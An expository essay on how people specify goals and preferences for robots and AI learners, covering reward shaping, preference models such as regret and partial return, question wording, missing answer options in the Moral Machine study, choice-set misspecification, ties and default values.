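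One remedy is to change how the software interprets the numbers. In simulations, programs that treated feedback as messages about which moves were correct learned both from simulated teachers who praised every correct step and from those who rewarded only arrival at the house. Most programs that added up rewards learned reliably only from the second group. However, messages about correct moves apply only to one room. The robot can't use them to work out what to do if someone moves the desk, and they don't include how much one thing matters compared with another.

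The software could also keep the points but make loops worthless. In a method that Muslimani and colleagues describe, called potential-based shaping, the designer gives each situation a progress value $\Phi$ instead of giving points to individual steps. A move from situation $s$ to situation $s'$ then earns an extra

$$\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

Suppose the door has a value of 0 and the desk has a value of 10, with a discount factor of 0.9. The robot earns 9 points for going to the desk and loses 10 for going back. The loss comes one step later, so it is discounted to 9, and the round trip earns nothing overall. Ana could rate how far along each situation is, which is close to what people seem to mean by praise, and the software would convert her ratings into safe rewards. Ho and colleagues' experiments suggest that such a form would suit people, but didn't test one.

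### When the user misjudges what the robot can do

All these mistakes concern what the numbers or ticks mean. People can also use the form correctly but be wrong about the robot. *Expectation Alignment* proves that no choice of numbers can fix some of these cases, and proposes treating the reward function a person enters as evidence of what they expected to happen.

The method works out which behaviors would be best under the person's reward function if the task were as the person pictures it. The person might want any situation that occurs in all of those behaviors, and might want to avoid any that occurs in none of them. The robot then looks for a plan that, in the real world, includes every situation the person might want and none that they might want to avoid. It asks about a situation only if no such plan exists.

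If Ana believes the robot can only set things down gently, she might reward only "the suitcase is on the floor by the desk". She doesn't expect the suitcase to ever land on its side, so the robot treats that as something she may want to avoid. It finds that it can put the suitcase down instead of dropping it, and does so without asking her. If the robot had no gentle way to let go, it would ask whether the suitcase may land on its side.

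In five kinds of simulated grid world, the method needed between 1.4 and 14.3 questions on average, with the most in one of the largest grids. A simplified version of an older method, which asked no questions, violated about one to six of the person's expectations in most settings. No people took part in these tests, and the software answered the questions itself, always correctly. The method also assumes that the robot already knows the person's mistaken beliefs, which may be harder to find out than what the person wants.

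Rani and colleagues' participants had little chance to make this kind of mistake because each had just watched a video of the robot doing the right thing. Real users start with only an idea of what they want. A score grid might help them in a way a checklist doesn't, because its columns list what the robot can do. For example, Ana might not have thought about dropping until she saw a "Drop" column.

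### An experiment that could settle the question

A better experiment would describe a result in words, or let people choose their own, instead of showing them the run to reproduce. It would randomly assign people to a checklist or a grid and score both the same way, by calculating every optimal run and checking whether each is acceptable. Some tasks would allow loops, some would include chance events, and some forms would omit a relevant fact. The experimenters would then repeat the scoring in a changed room to see whether the extra ticks and numbers do any harm. If each person entered one specification, distinguishing a 60% success rate from a 75% success rate would take about 150 people per form.

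Half of each group should also see what the robot would do, including an error message for an impossible goal, and be able to revise. If people's goals improve once they get that message, the form's lack of feedback mostly explains the 18%. If people with grids watch the robot go round in circles and still can't stop it, as happened with the virtual dogs, a preview won't be enough, and the interface should stop asking them for points.

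## Do answers to comparisons mean what the algorithm assumes?

If an interface only has people choose the better of two runs, they don't have to enter points. But the algorithm still has to convert their choices into points, and those points depend on what the algorithm assumes people were judging.

Suppose Ana compares two short clips of a delivery van. In one, the van drives away from its destination and picks up coins. In the other, it collects nothing but heads straight for the destination. She chooses the second. Her choice means coins are bad if she was judging what the van collected, but only that the coins weren't worth the detour if she was judging the van's decisions.

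### Three ways to judge a clip

In their experiments on preference models, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues consider three measures people might use to compare clips. *Partial return* is the reward collected during the clip, and most algorithms that learn from comparisons assume people judge by it. *Regret* is how far the decisions in the clip fell short of the best ones available. *Change in expected return* is the reward collected during the clip plus the reward expected from its end onward, minus the reward that was expected from its start.

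For a clip that passes through situations $s_0$ to $s_n$, with action $a_t$ and reward $r_t$ at each step, and with no discounting:

$$\text{partial return}=\sum_{t=0}^{n-1}r_t$$

$$\text{regret}=\sum_{t=0}^{n-1}\big(V^*(s_t)-Q^*(s_t,a_t)\big)$$

$$\text{change in expected return}=\sum_{t=0}^{n-1}r_t+V^*(s_n)-V^*(s_0)$$

$V^*(s)$ is the most reward the robot can expect from situation $s$ onward, and $Q^*(s,a)$ is the most it can expect if it takes action $a$ first. The algorithm puts one of these measures into the Bradley-Terry formula, where higher regret makes a clip less likely to be preferred.

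The three can all disagree. In a simplified version of the study's delivery game, the van starts 10 squares from its destination. Each move subtracts 1 point, each coin adds 1 point (once), and arriving adds 50, so driving straight there earns 40. The van can also enter a tunnel next to the start without losing points. Half the time it comes out 4 squares from the destination, and half the time it hits a sheep, which subtracts 50 points and ends the run. Entering the tunnel therefore earns $(46-50)/2=-2$ points on average, which is far worse than driving straight there.

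| Three-step clip | Partial return | Regret | Change in expected return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drives away from the destination, collecting three coins | 0 | 3 | −3 |
| Drives toward the destination | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| Enters the tunnel, is lucky, then drives two squares closer | −2 | 42 | 6 |

Partial return favors the coins, regret favors the direct route, and change in expected return favors the lucky gamble. With $\beta=1$, the Bradley-Terry formula gives Ana a 95% chance of choosing the direct route over the coins if she judges by regret, but a 5% chance if she judges by partial return.

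Now suppose the algorithm has to infer the value of a coin from Ana's choice of the direct route. Both clips contain three moves, and only one contains coins, so under partial return a coin must have negative value. A robot that learned this would go out of its way to avoid coins. Under regret, the algorithm also counts the rest of the journey. The coin clip leaves the van 13 squares from the destination instead of 7, so its three coins would have to make up for six extra moves. Ana's choice then implies only that a coin is worth less than two moves.

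Whether the measures disagree depends on the clips. When nothing in the task is random, regret and change in expected return always give the same order. If both clips also start in the same place and continue to the end of the task, partial return gives that order too, because there is no future left to judge. Ana's suitcase runs were complete, so it made no difference which measure she used. Most feedback for training language models concerns single responses, where the differences also largely disappear, as Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues point out. The differences matter for clips of robots, and would matter for long conversations or projects that people judge in parts.

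A wrong assumption sometimes does little harm. If people judge by regret and the algorithm assumes partial return, it can learn how good each move is in the current situation instead of what the person values. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite a proof of this and suggest it may explain why one of their mismatched combinations produced good behavior. But these ratings of moves, like praise for each correct step a virtual dog takes toward a destination, stop being useful if the destination moves.

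### Changing the answers instead of the assumption

One remedy is to have algorithms assume that people judge by regret, which earlier research found to fit people's choices better. But the algorithm then has to re-estimate the best possible behavior for each reward function it considers, which takes more computation. Any formula will also fit some people badly. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues therefore tried instead to bring people's answers closer to whichever measure the algorithm uses.

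The researchers first taught online participants the delivery game, including the points for roads, coins, roadblocks, sheep and the destination. Participants drove the van on practice maps, then chose between pairs of clips, most of them three moves long. The researchers compared a control group with people they had tried to influence. The table shows how often the target measure correctly predicted people's choices, assuming they always chose the clip that did better on it.

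| Method | Target measure | People (influenced / control) | Control | Influenced | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Show the number | Partial return | 39 / 42 | 48.6% | 75.3% | Yes |
| Show the number | Regret | 43 / 42 | 55.9% | 75.8% | Yes |
| Train people | Partial return | 10 / 10 | 53.7% | 75.5% | Yes |
| Train people | Regret | 10 / 10 | 68.8% | 75.4% | Yes |
| Train, then switch games | Partial return | 10 / 10 | 60.0% | 86.3% | Yes |
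| Train, then switch games | Regret | 10 / 10 | 72.9% | 72.6% | No |
| Change the question | Partial return | 9 / 9 | 54.8% | 65.2% | Yes |
| Change the question | Regret | 9 / 9 | 69.9% | 68.7% | No |
| Change the question, game with chance | Change in expected return | 10 / 10 | 67.8% | 69.4% | No |
| Change the question, game with chance | Regret | 10 / 10 | 65.9% | 61.2% | No |

In all four experiments without chance, regret predicted the control groups' choices better than partial return did. So when nobody influences them, people seem to judge decisions more than immediate rewards, which is not what most algorithms assume. But regret failed to predict between about a quarter and almost half of the choices, so it isn't a complete account of how people choose.

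### Showing the number and training people to use it

In the largest experiment, the screen showed each clip's partial return (labeled "score") or its regret (labeled "opportunity cost"), along with the figures used to calculate it. Participants answered the question "Which shows better behavior?" without being told to use the numbers, though many evidently did. The experiment is a proof of concept, because calculating these numbers requires the reward function that the comparisons are meant to reveal.

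Training avoids that problem once the person starts answering. One group learned to calculate the "score so far", and another to estimate the "biggest possible final score". The second is an easier way to teach regret, because when two clips start in the same place and nothing is random, the clip with the bigger possible final score has less regret. Participants practiced on 18 pairs, with feedback on the last 12, and then judged 50 pairs on a new map.

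The final question also differed between groups. The researchers asked the trained groups which path had the highest "score so far" or "biggest possible final score", and asked the control group "Which path do you prefer?" So the experiment shows that people can follow a rule when the question names it, but not that training would change their answers to an ordinary question about preference.

Answers that fit the target measure also didn't guarantee a good reward function. People trained on regret gave answers that led to near-optimal driving more often than the control group's did, but the answers of people trained on partial return led to comparatively poor driving. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the choice of clips. When two clips have the same number of moves, adding 2 points to every move raises both totals equally, so comparing them can't show whether a move loses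 1 point or earns 1. But a van that earns a point per move will drive around forever. The learned reward functions improved when the researchers added 50 artificial comparisons in which one van reached the destination early.

To see whether training carries over, they taught another set of participants either partial return or regret in the delivery game, then gave them a game with different points in which a spaceship had to reach Earth. Only the partial-return training carried over. The researchers suspect fatigue, because the regret group found it harder to focus and felt less able to work out the measure. But that group rated the difficulty of focusing at only 2.4 out of 7, compared with 1.2 for the partial-return group, so they can't have been very tired. The researchers also mention a simpler possibility, that regret already described the control group's answers fairly well, which left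 less room for improvement.

### Changing only the question

Rewording a question takes almost no effort. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues replaced "Which path do you prefer?" with "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" to encourage answers based on partial return, and with "Which path reflects better decision-making?" to encourage answers based on regret. Only the question about immediate outcomes had a significant effect on people's choices, but both led to better reward functions than the neutral question.

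The researchers then added tunnels with random exits to the game, so that regret and change in expected return could differ. They used the decision-making question again for regret and asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" for change in expected return. Neither question significantly moved answers toward its target, but the "start with" question instead made answers fit regret significantly better. This could be a chance result, given how many comparisons the researchers tested. If it is real, a designer can't tell what a question does from how it sounds. The researchers chose the wordings for the version without random exits by voting among themselves, so better ones may well exist.

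The small experiments are weaker evidence than their p-values suggest, because the tests treat each answer as independent even though each person gave up to 50. The effect of asking about immediate outcomes is about 45 answers out of 437, which two or three people could have produced by taking the question very literally.

The researchers also excluded many people, mostly for failing a test of how well they understood the game. They removed 33 of 60 people from the first question experiment and 19 of 49 from the first training experiment. In the training experiment, they removed only 1 of the 11 people trained on regret, but 9 of 19 in each of the other groups. The regret training may therefore have taught people the game better, as well as teaching them the measure. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reply that a group that only knew the points better would fit every measure better, whereas the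 influenced groups generally fit their own target best. This rules out better knowledge as the whole explanation, but it could still be part of it.

### Convenient answers and truthful answers

A critic could object that these methods teach people to give the answers that best suit the algorithm instead of their true answers. Participants' ratings give this objection some support. When asked how often they agreed with the rule they had learned, those trained on partial return averaged 4.2 out of 7, and those trained on regret averaged 6.3. Many in the partial-return group were apparently choosing clips they didn't think were better.

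Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reply that they change only how the person uses their underlying reward function to answer, and leave the function itself untouched. They give the example of a lottery, where winning is better than losing but buying a ticket is still a bad decision. Someone can truthfully say both without changing how much they value money. On this view, "Which path do you prefer?" is ambiguous, and a clearer question lets people answer truthfully in a way the algorithm can interpret correctly.

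This reply is reasonable, and the researchers could check part of it in the study. They had taught everyone the same points, so they could compare what the algorithm learned with the right answer, and the influenced answers usually led to better driving. But the participants were applying someone else's values, so the training could not have distorted wishes of their own.

When Ana judges clips of a robot with her own suitcase, there is no list of correct points. If she has trained on partial return, her answers may fit it better because she now reports the same wishes in a different form, or because she has stopped caring about anything that happens after a clip ends. The fit would look equally good in both cases. It is also unclear how to train her, because "score so far" means nothing to someone who has no score. Even in the experiment that switched games, participants learned the new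 game's points before making comparisons. For Ana, the realistic option is to reword the question, which had the weakest effects.

Each measure also requires different knowledge. To judge a decision, Ana has to know what else the robot could have done. If she believes it can only set things down gently, she will misjudge any clip in which it has the chance to drop the suitcase. Immediate outcomes are easier to judge because she can see them, which is a reason to ask about them even though people seem to judge decisions more naturally. Showing complete runs would often remove the need to choose between decisions and immediate outcomes, but the videos would be longer.

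### Choosing clips that show a real trade-off

Designers can also make the comparison itself clearer. If the shortest route to a customer is also the safest, a robot optimizing for speed and one optimizing for safety will take the same route, and a comparison can't reveal which of the two goals matters more. *CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) looks for situations where the two robots would take different routes. It picks several sets of weights that fit the person's answers so far and works out the best run for each. It then shows the person the two runs whose comparison should narrow down the weights most. It also alters the simulated surroundings, for instance by moving a laptop into the robot's path or changing a road's surface.

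In a study of CRED, 25 people taught a robot to carry coffee across a table and to deliver food through a street network, answering six questions per task with each of three methods. The researchers measured the correlation between the learned rewards and a reference, where 1 is perfect. For deliveries, the median was 0.78 with CRED, 0.57 with random runs in random surroundings, and 0.38 with a method that varied its current best guess. For the coffee task, the medians were 0.97, 0.75 and 0.51 in the same order, though the difference between 0.97 and 0.75 wasn't significant. People also found CRED's pairs easier to compare (6 out of 7, against 4.5 and 5 for the other methods) and less demanding.

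One likely reason is that both of CRED's runs are sensible attempts at the task under different priorities. The random runs didn't have to reach the goal, and the researchers report that people found them harder to interpret. Partial return and regret can also disagree about incomplete runs, and this ambiguity may have made the random method perform worse, although the study didn't test this.

As in the delivery game, participants didn't supply their own objectives. The researchers told them to avoid crossing asphalt and mentioned that grass might use more energy. The reference was more precise, penalizing a stretch of asphalt two and a half times as much as the same length of grass. People who followed the instructions but weighed grass differently would have lowered the correlation without making a mistake.

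### Telling people what to look at

People may also base their answers on different features from the ones a robot is trying to learn about. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) addresses this for a robot that has already learned from demonstrations. Someone who shows it how to carry coffee may carefully avoid a laptop but pay little attention to how close the mug gets to a person. The robot detects the neglected feature, discards what it had inferred about that feature, and looks for pairs of trajectories that differ in it. With each pair, it shows a message that names the feature and adds, "Please focus on these features when comparing the two trajectories."

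The message changes what the algorithm takes the answer to mean. Each feature $l$ gets its own reliability $\beta_l$ in the formula:

$$P(A\succ B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\sum_l\beta_l w_l(\phi_l(A)-\phi_l(B))}}$$

where $w_l$ is the feature's weight and $\phi_l(A)$ is its total over run A. After the message, the algorithm sets $\beta_l$ to zero for every feature the message doesn't name. If Ana ignores the message and picks a run because it stays away from the laptop, the algorithm will attribute her choice to the distance from people. If that run also happens to pass closer to her, it will conclude that she likes having hot coffee nearby.

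Twelve people tried four versions of the system, with the message, the corrected starting assumptions, both or neither. They answered ten questions for each of two tasks. The message and the corrected assumptions each significantly improved the learned rewards, and they helped more together. The message also made questions easier to answer, made their purpose clearer and reduced workload. It didn't significantly improve people's sense that they could express what the robot needed to learn, and their rankings of the four versions showed no significant preference. One participant wasn't "sure how much to prioritize" the named feature over the others.

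That participant had identified a real problem. If Ana considers only how far the coffee is from people, her answers can show that farther is better, but not how much closer to the laptop she would let the robot go to gain that distance. In Merker and colleagues' simulations with one neglected feature, results with the message peaked after a few questions and then declined. When they added the message to an ordinary starting belief, results leveled off below those without it, even when the message named the correct feature. They suggest widening the person's attention as the robot learns. In the user study, the researchers also told the robot which feature it had learned badly, so no message pointed people to the wrong one.

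### Asking why

Other designs let people choose a run freely and then ask why, as Basu and colleagues did with driving styles in a 2018 study. After 20 questions of each kind, the ten participants chose the style learned with the extra question 74% of the time.

The algorithm also assumes that people answer the follow-up question by naming the feature whose weight, multiplied by the difference between the two runs, is largest. Suppose Ana's score for a run drops by 1 point for each second of delay and 2 points for each unit of jolting, and the runs differ by 30 seconds and 5 units. Under this assumption she would say "time", which accounts for 30 points, compared with 10 for jolting. If she says "jolting" because she generally cares more about it, the algorithm will overestimate its weight.

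People may also not know why they chose, and Basu and colleagues let them say so. In simulation, this option improved learning. But learning got much worse when the algorithm chose its questions using a more realistic model of the person, one that allowed for "don't know" answers. This may have interfered with how it picked informative questions.

Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, asked people to compare the features of two mushrooms and describe which features mattered. The algorithm assumed that any feature they didn't mention was irrelevant to that choice. It then created extra comparisons by swapping the mushrooms' values for the unmentioned features and keeping the person's answer. For example, if someone mentioned color and smell but not weight, the algorithm could swap the mushrooms' weights without changing the answer.

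Reward functions learned this way were more accurate than those learned from choices alone, especially when few features mattered. But if Ana leaves "upright" out of her reason because it seems obvious, the method will generate false evidence that it doesn't matter to her. Peng and colleagues reduce this risk by treating a feature as irrelevant only for the values in that pair.

They also tested how demanding the questions were, with 36 people in three groups of 12. People who compared features as well as whole mushrooms found their preferences harder to describe, got more frustrated and took longer than people who only chose mushrooms. A third group, which made both kinds of comparison and also wrote descriptions, showed no significant increase in any of these over the people who only chose mushrooms. Adding a writing task is unlikely to make the work easier, so the difference between the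 second and third groups may be due to chance. The researchers gave these participants reward functions to apply as well, so nobody had to work out their own reasons.

### Answers meant to teach the AI

All these methods assume that people report what they prefer. People who know that an AI will learn from their answers may instead choose what they want it to learn. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024), in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, studied this with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and both get nothing if the other rejects the offer. The researchers told some participants that their responses would train an AI to make proposals. According to WashU's article about the research, *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, each of the five experiments had about 200 to 300 participants, who played for $1 to $6.

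Participants who believed they were training an AI insisted on fairer splits, even when that cost them money, and whether or not they would benefit from the training. They kept doing so when they played again and the researchers told them that no AI would learn from their choices. So teaching an AI can also affect answers that a researcher later collects for comparison.

The researchers didn't ask about people's motives, and Kool said that participants might not have been thinking about future consequences at all. *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025) reports three further experiments in which people trained an AI that would respond to proposals in a later session. Someone planning ahead could accept low offers, both to keep the money and to teach the AI to do the same. Participants tended to reject unfair offers instead, which suggests they were reacting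 quickly to unfairness more than following a strategy.

The altered answers may be closer to the objective, because an objective describes what the system should do, which is different from what people accept when their own money is at stake. Mixing the two kinds of answers causes problems, because an algorithm that assumes people answered for themselves will misinterpret the answers of those who were trying to teach it. These experiments show that knowing about the training can change people's choices, but they don't show how much it would change Ana's, because accepting an offer is different from comparing two videos.

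### An experiment with people's own objectives

No one has thoroughly tested these methods on people who bring their own objectives, which is the main gap in this evidence. Researchers could do so without knowing the right answer in advance by checking what an algorithm learns from clips against people's choices between complete runs. This would work in a deterministic task because partial return, regret and change in expected return all rank complete runs from the same start in the same order.

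Participants would choose a task whose result they care about, such as how a robot should tidy their desk. The researchers would randomly assign them to receive a plain question, a reworded one or training in one of the measures. Everyone would judge clips, and the algorithm would learn a reward function using the measure that matches the person's group. It would then predict their choices between complete runs they hadn't seen. If influencing people helps the algorithm learn what they want, its predictions should be better for the influenced groups than for the group that got the plain question.

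A separate test of the objection about truthfulness could compare how trained and untrained people choose between complete runs. The two groups should choose similarly if training leaves people's wishes unchanged. If people trained on partial return start to favor complete runs that collect rewards early but end badly, the training has changed what they want as well as how they answer. Telling half of each group that an AI will learn from their choices would also show whether people then choose in order to teach it rather than to report what they prefer.

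The analysis would have to treat each person, rather than each answer, as one data point. If prediction accuracy typically varies by about 15 percentage points from person to person, detecting an average improvement of 10 points would take about 35 people per group, nearly four times as many as in the experiment that reworded the question.

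## How the options, preset values and layout change what people specify

A designer can change people's answers by rewording a question, but also by choosing which answers the form offers, which values it fills in beforehand, what numbers it accepts and how finely it divides the list of things that matter. Ana sees only the finished form. If she has no preference but the form has no button for "either is fine", she presses one of the others, and the software records a preference anyway.

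### Answers the form leaves out

The best-known dispute about a missing option concerns *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018), which showed website visitors accidents that a self-driving car couldn't avoid. Each accident had two possible outcomes, such as hitting three elderly pedestrians or swerving and killing three passengers, and visitors clicked the one they preferred. The researchers estimated the influence of nine factors from 39.61 million of these decisions. Visitors were 49 percentage points more likely to spare young characters than elderly ones, which means sparing the young about three times in four in a straight choice between the two. They also favored women over men, athletes over overweight people and executives over homeless people, though less strongly.

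Germany's ethics commission on automated driving proposed in 2017 that cars should not distinguish between people by personal features such as age. Awad and colleagues accept that policymakers don't have to follow public opinion, but they predict a strong backlash when a car that gives children no priority kills a child.

However, visitors had no way to say that a car should ignore age. In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) randomly gave 2,352 people in the US and the UK one of two forms. One form had two answers to each question, such as killing men to save women or the reverse, and the other added a third, treating the lives of both groups equally. When people had only two answers, 87.7% chose to save women, but 97.9% of those offered the third answer chose equal treatment.

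Someone can want a car to ignore gender and still choose to save the woman if they have to pick, so the same person could give both answers. But an algorithm that learned only from the two-way answers would go wrong. With $\beta=1$, the Bradley-Terry formula converts the 87.7% preference for saving women into a bonus of almost 2 points. A car with that bonus would take gender into account in every close case, even though almost everyone who could ask for something else did.

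Bigman and Gray excluded 647 people who failed attention checks. One check asked whether the form had offered equal treatment as an answer, so they may have excluded some people who overlooked it. These exclusions can't explain the result, because even if all 647 had seen that answer and rejected it, 64% would still have chosen to treat men and women equally.

In their *Reply to* Bigman and Gray, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues object that the third answer was the only one that didn't mention killing. They argue that it would be just as accurate to offer a car that kills children and elderly people indiscriminately. Bigman and Gray had partly anticipated this objection with a second study, in which the third answer was a car that decides who to save and who to kill without considering personal features. For half of the questions, support for equal treatment was 16 to 27 percentage points lower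 than in the first study, but large majorities still chose it on the questions about gender, fitness and status.

Awad and colleagues also point out that every accident involved at least two factors, so visitors who wanted the car to ignore age could have chosen based on another factor. If millions had done so, the estimated effect of age would have been close to zero. That is true, but those visitors would have had to work out for themselves how to vote for ignoring age, because the screen didn't offer that option.

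Their best evidence comes from an optional page that visitors could open after judging 13 accidents. It had a slider for each factor, and the middle position meant equal treatment. The table compares the three methods.

| Factor | Two-way choices on the website | Bigman and Gray's third answer | Website sliders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | Spare women | 97.9% equal (92.6% with the second wording) | Most often equal |
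| Social status | Spare higher status | 84.7% equal (second wording) | Most often equal |
| Age | Spare the young, strongly | About 80% equal | Toward the young |
| Crossing legally | Spare the law-abiding | 53.1% spare the law-abiding (second wording) | Toward the law-abiding |

Equal treatment regardless of gender or status is the most common answer in every format that lets people ask for it. The disagreement about age remains, and the sliders' starting positions may have contributed to it, as explained below.

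The missing answer might also be a compromise. In an experiment described in *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (2026), some people choose between two responses to a dilemma, while others can also choose a compromise or a response that reframes the problem. Ana might similarly reject both a fast robot that drops her suitcase and a slow one that doesn't, and prefer one that asks her each time.

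### When the software is wrong about what people could choose

The researchers in *The Moral Machine experiment* knew which answers were on the screen, but a system can be wrong about which options a person considered. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020) study the effects of this error in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*. In their example, flashy packaging leads a shopper to notice only the more expensive of two packs of peanuts, and the shopper buys it. A robot that assumes the shopper considered both packs infers that the shopper likes flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

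The mistake enters through the bottom half of the choice formula:

$$P(c\mid R,C)=\frac{e^{\beta R(c)}}{\sum_{c'\in C}e^{\beta R(c')}}$$

Here $c$ is the option the person chose, $R$ is a possible reward function, and $C$ is the set of options the person could have chosen. If the system has the wrong $C$, it compares the choice with the wrong alternatives.

Suppose Ana wants her robot to move slowly. Her phone offers only "fast" and "very fast", so she picks "fast", but a software error records the options as "slow" and "fast". Before her choice, the system assigns equal probability to each step up in speed being worth +2 or −2 points to her. With $\beta=1$, it then calculates an 88% probability that she likes speed, whereas with the correct list it would have calculated an 88% probability that she dislikes it.

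Other errors do little harm. Suppose the phone shows all three settings, Ana picks "slow", and the system's record of her options omits "very fast". The system then assigns an 88% probability to her disliking speed, when it could have assigned 98%. Its conclusion is still right, because she rejected the missing option anyway.

Freedman and colleagues found the same contrast in simulations. A simulated person showed a robot the best route they could think of across a grid with patches of lava. The robot inferred a reward function from that route and from its assumption about which routes the person had considered. The researchers measured how much worse the robot performed than it would have if it had assumed the correct set. When the best route was in both the person's set and the robot's, and one set contained the other, the average loss was 0.04 if the robot's set was too small and −0.04,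 an improvement, if it was too large. The researchers prove that such errors cancel out on average if the person would choose the same route from either set and each set is equally likely to be the person's or the robot's.

The average loss rose to 2.06 when the two sets partly overlapped and only the robot's set included the best route. In one case, the person had two bad routes and chose the one with slightly less lava. The robot compared that route with shorter ones that had less lava, and inferred that the person preferred long routes through lava. Such reversals were rare, so the median loss was zero, but the largest loss was 24.7.

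A single word can apparently cause this kind of mistake. Freedman and colleagues also simulated a person who considers only routes that end at the "goal", because people tend to think a goal is where a task ends. The robot treated the goal as one feature among several, so it assumed the person had considered and rejected a route that avoided the lava but ended elsewhere, and it learned a badly wrong reward function.

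Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming too large a set of options if in doubt. In Ana's case, a system that assumed all three speeds were on the screen would have learned nothing from "fast" about whether she likes speed, which is better than learning the opposite of the truth. The researchers mostly generated the sets at random and involved no real people, so the size of these losses is weak evidence about actual forms. A form can also record which options it displayed, although it can't record which ones Ana noticed.

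### Ties and "can't tell"

Some forms have no button for a tie, and others have one but discourage its use. In the human study in *Residual Reward Models*, the researchers asked the five volunteers to avoid ties so that each of the 400 comparisons would yield a decision. *Mind the Gap* (2026), which studies language models instead of people, offers "equal" and "depends" as answers to moral dilemmas. It reports how often the models choose these answers but excludes them when ranking the models' values.

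Discarding ties can make a weak preference look strong. Suppose Ana judges 100 pairs in which one run is slightly gentler and the other slightly faster. She can't decide in 80 cases, prefers the gentler run in 15 and the faster one in 5. Without the ties, the gentler run wins 75% of the time, which the Bradley-Terry formula converts into an advantage of 1.10 points at $\beta=1$. If each tie counts as half a win for each run, the gentler run wins 55% of the time and its advantage is 0.20 points, less than a fifth as large.

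Forcing Ana to choose would be fairly harmless if she tossed a coin whenever she couldn't decide, because the result would still be about 55%. But people may rely on other information on the screen instead. The volunteers in *Residual Reward Models* could easily have used the scores above the clips to break ties. If Ana did that and the faster run always had the higher score, the gentler run would win only 15 of the 100 comparisons. The study had no group that could answer "tie", so it can't show how often this happened.

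A tie can also be more informative than a choice. Suppose the traveler has to say whether they would pay 8 dollars to arrive ten minutes earlier. A yes or a no only halves the range of possible prices, but if they can't decide, their price is probably close to 80 cents a minute.

A traveler might answer "it depends" because they would pay 8 dollars to catch a flight but not to get home, in which case the form is missing a feature, the purpose of the trip. Someone who answers "can't tell" because two clips look identical is telling us more about the clips than about what they want. A form that offers one button for both answers will record them as the same.

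The designer still has a good reason to avoid ties, since people's time is limited and some would press "tie" to avoid thinking. One compromise is to let people declare a tie and then ask which way they lean. The software could record both answers so that it doesn't treat a slight leaning as a firm preference.

### Values the form fills in

A default is a value that stands unless the person changes it. *Does changing defaults save lives?* (2019), a review of organ donation policies, describes a study from 2003 in which Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein asked 161 people online whether they would be organ donors. Among people asked to imagine living in a state where donors have to sign up, 42% agreed to donate. The figure was 82% when everyone was a donor unless they opted out, and 79% when there was no default.

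Changing the answer took one click, so effort can't explain much of the gap. People may take a default as a recommendation or feel that giving it up would be a loss.

The gap in registrations between European countries was even larger, at nearly 60 percentage points. The gap in actual donations was much smaller. Johnson and Goldstein estimated that making donation the default raised the rate from 14.1 to 16.4 donors per million people, after adjusting for differences such as medical facilities and religion. Families can object, and hospitals may lack the means to use an organ. The 2019 review likewise treats the default as one factor among many. A robot's planner receives the form's entries directly, without such intermediaries, so a default that changes the entries could change the robot's behavior just as much.

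Defaults also affect answers about how to treat other people. In *Default pull*, players decided how much of a sum of money to give away, and the top option was already selected, as if by accident. Changing the top option changed the average gift by up to 17% of the total sum. Valasek, Vorjohann and Wang, in *Fairness Preferences, Inequality Acceptance and Default Effects*, tested a standard method for measuring how much inequality people accept between workers. Changing the default reduced the inequality people chose by more than 65%. They suggest that people judge a division against a mixture of what they consider fair and the default.

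These are individual experiments, and researchers disagree about how well such effects hold up generally. A *nudge* changes how a choice is presented without changing the options or prices, and defaults are one kind. Mertens and colleagues combined 447 effects of nudges and found an average of 0.43 standard deviations. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, argue that journals mostly published the successful experiments, and that no evidence of an average effect remains after correcting for this. *The Power and Peril of Precise vs. Round Health Message Interventions* cites a similar gap between the average effect in academic publications (8.7%) and in trials by organizations that apply nudges in practice (1.4%).

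Data Colada, a blog about research methods, objected that an average over such different interventions is meaningless. Maier and colleagues had themselves written that some nudges might work even if the average one doesn't (quoted in PsyPost's *Re-analysis of meta-analysis reveals no evidence for nudging*). So the dispute doesn't settle whether defaults work. *A meta-analytic cognitive framework of nudge and sludge* estimates the average effect of defaults separately, at 0.58 standard deviations, but from only 14 effects and with a plausible range of 0.17 to 1.00.

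None of these studies tests a default in a form for entering goals or rewards, so applying their findings on organ donation and gifts of money to Ana's checklist is an inference. It is plausible because leaving a box alone is equally easy on either kind of form, but Ana may care more about her own suitcase than a volunteer cares about an imaginary state's donor policy.

The Moral Machine's sliders come closest to a test of preset values. Each visitor's sliders started at a rough estimate of that visitor's preferences, based on their 13 decisions. More than 99% of visitors moved at least one slider. Of those 585,531 people, 581,496 moved the most frequently changed slider, but only 190,862 (33%) moved the least frequently changed one. People who left a slider alone may have agreed with the estimate or may not have bothered to correct it. Awad and colleagues found a similar pattern when they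 included only people who had moved each slider. This is reassuring, but someone who starts near "save the young" might still finish closer to it than if they had started in the middle.

No group's sliders started in the middle, so the effect of the starting positions is unknown. Starting in the middle would not have been neutral, because the midpoint on the Moral Machine's page meant equal treatment, and anyone who skipped a slider would have given that answer. *Where Should I Start?*, a study of sliders in web surveys, notes that designers may choose the midpoint because they assume it is unbiased.

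An unticked fact or a zero in a score grid counts as an answer, and it looks the same whether the person doesn't care about that item or hasn't thought about it. Ana can at least see and change these values, which she can't do with a hidden discount factor.

### Numbers the form won't accept

The range of weights a form allows can also affect the result. Shi and Knox begin their search for a person's weights with values from 0 to 1, which assumes that the designer has defined every feature so that more of it is better. If that assumption is wrong, they advise starting with −1 to 1.

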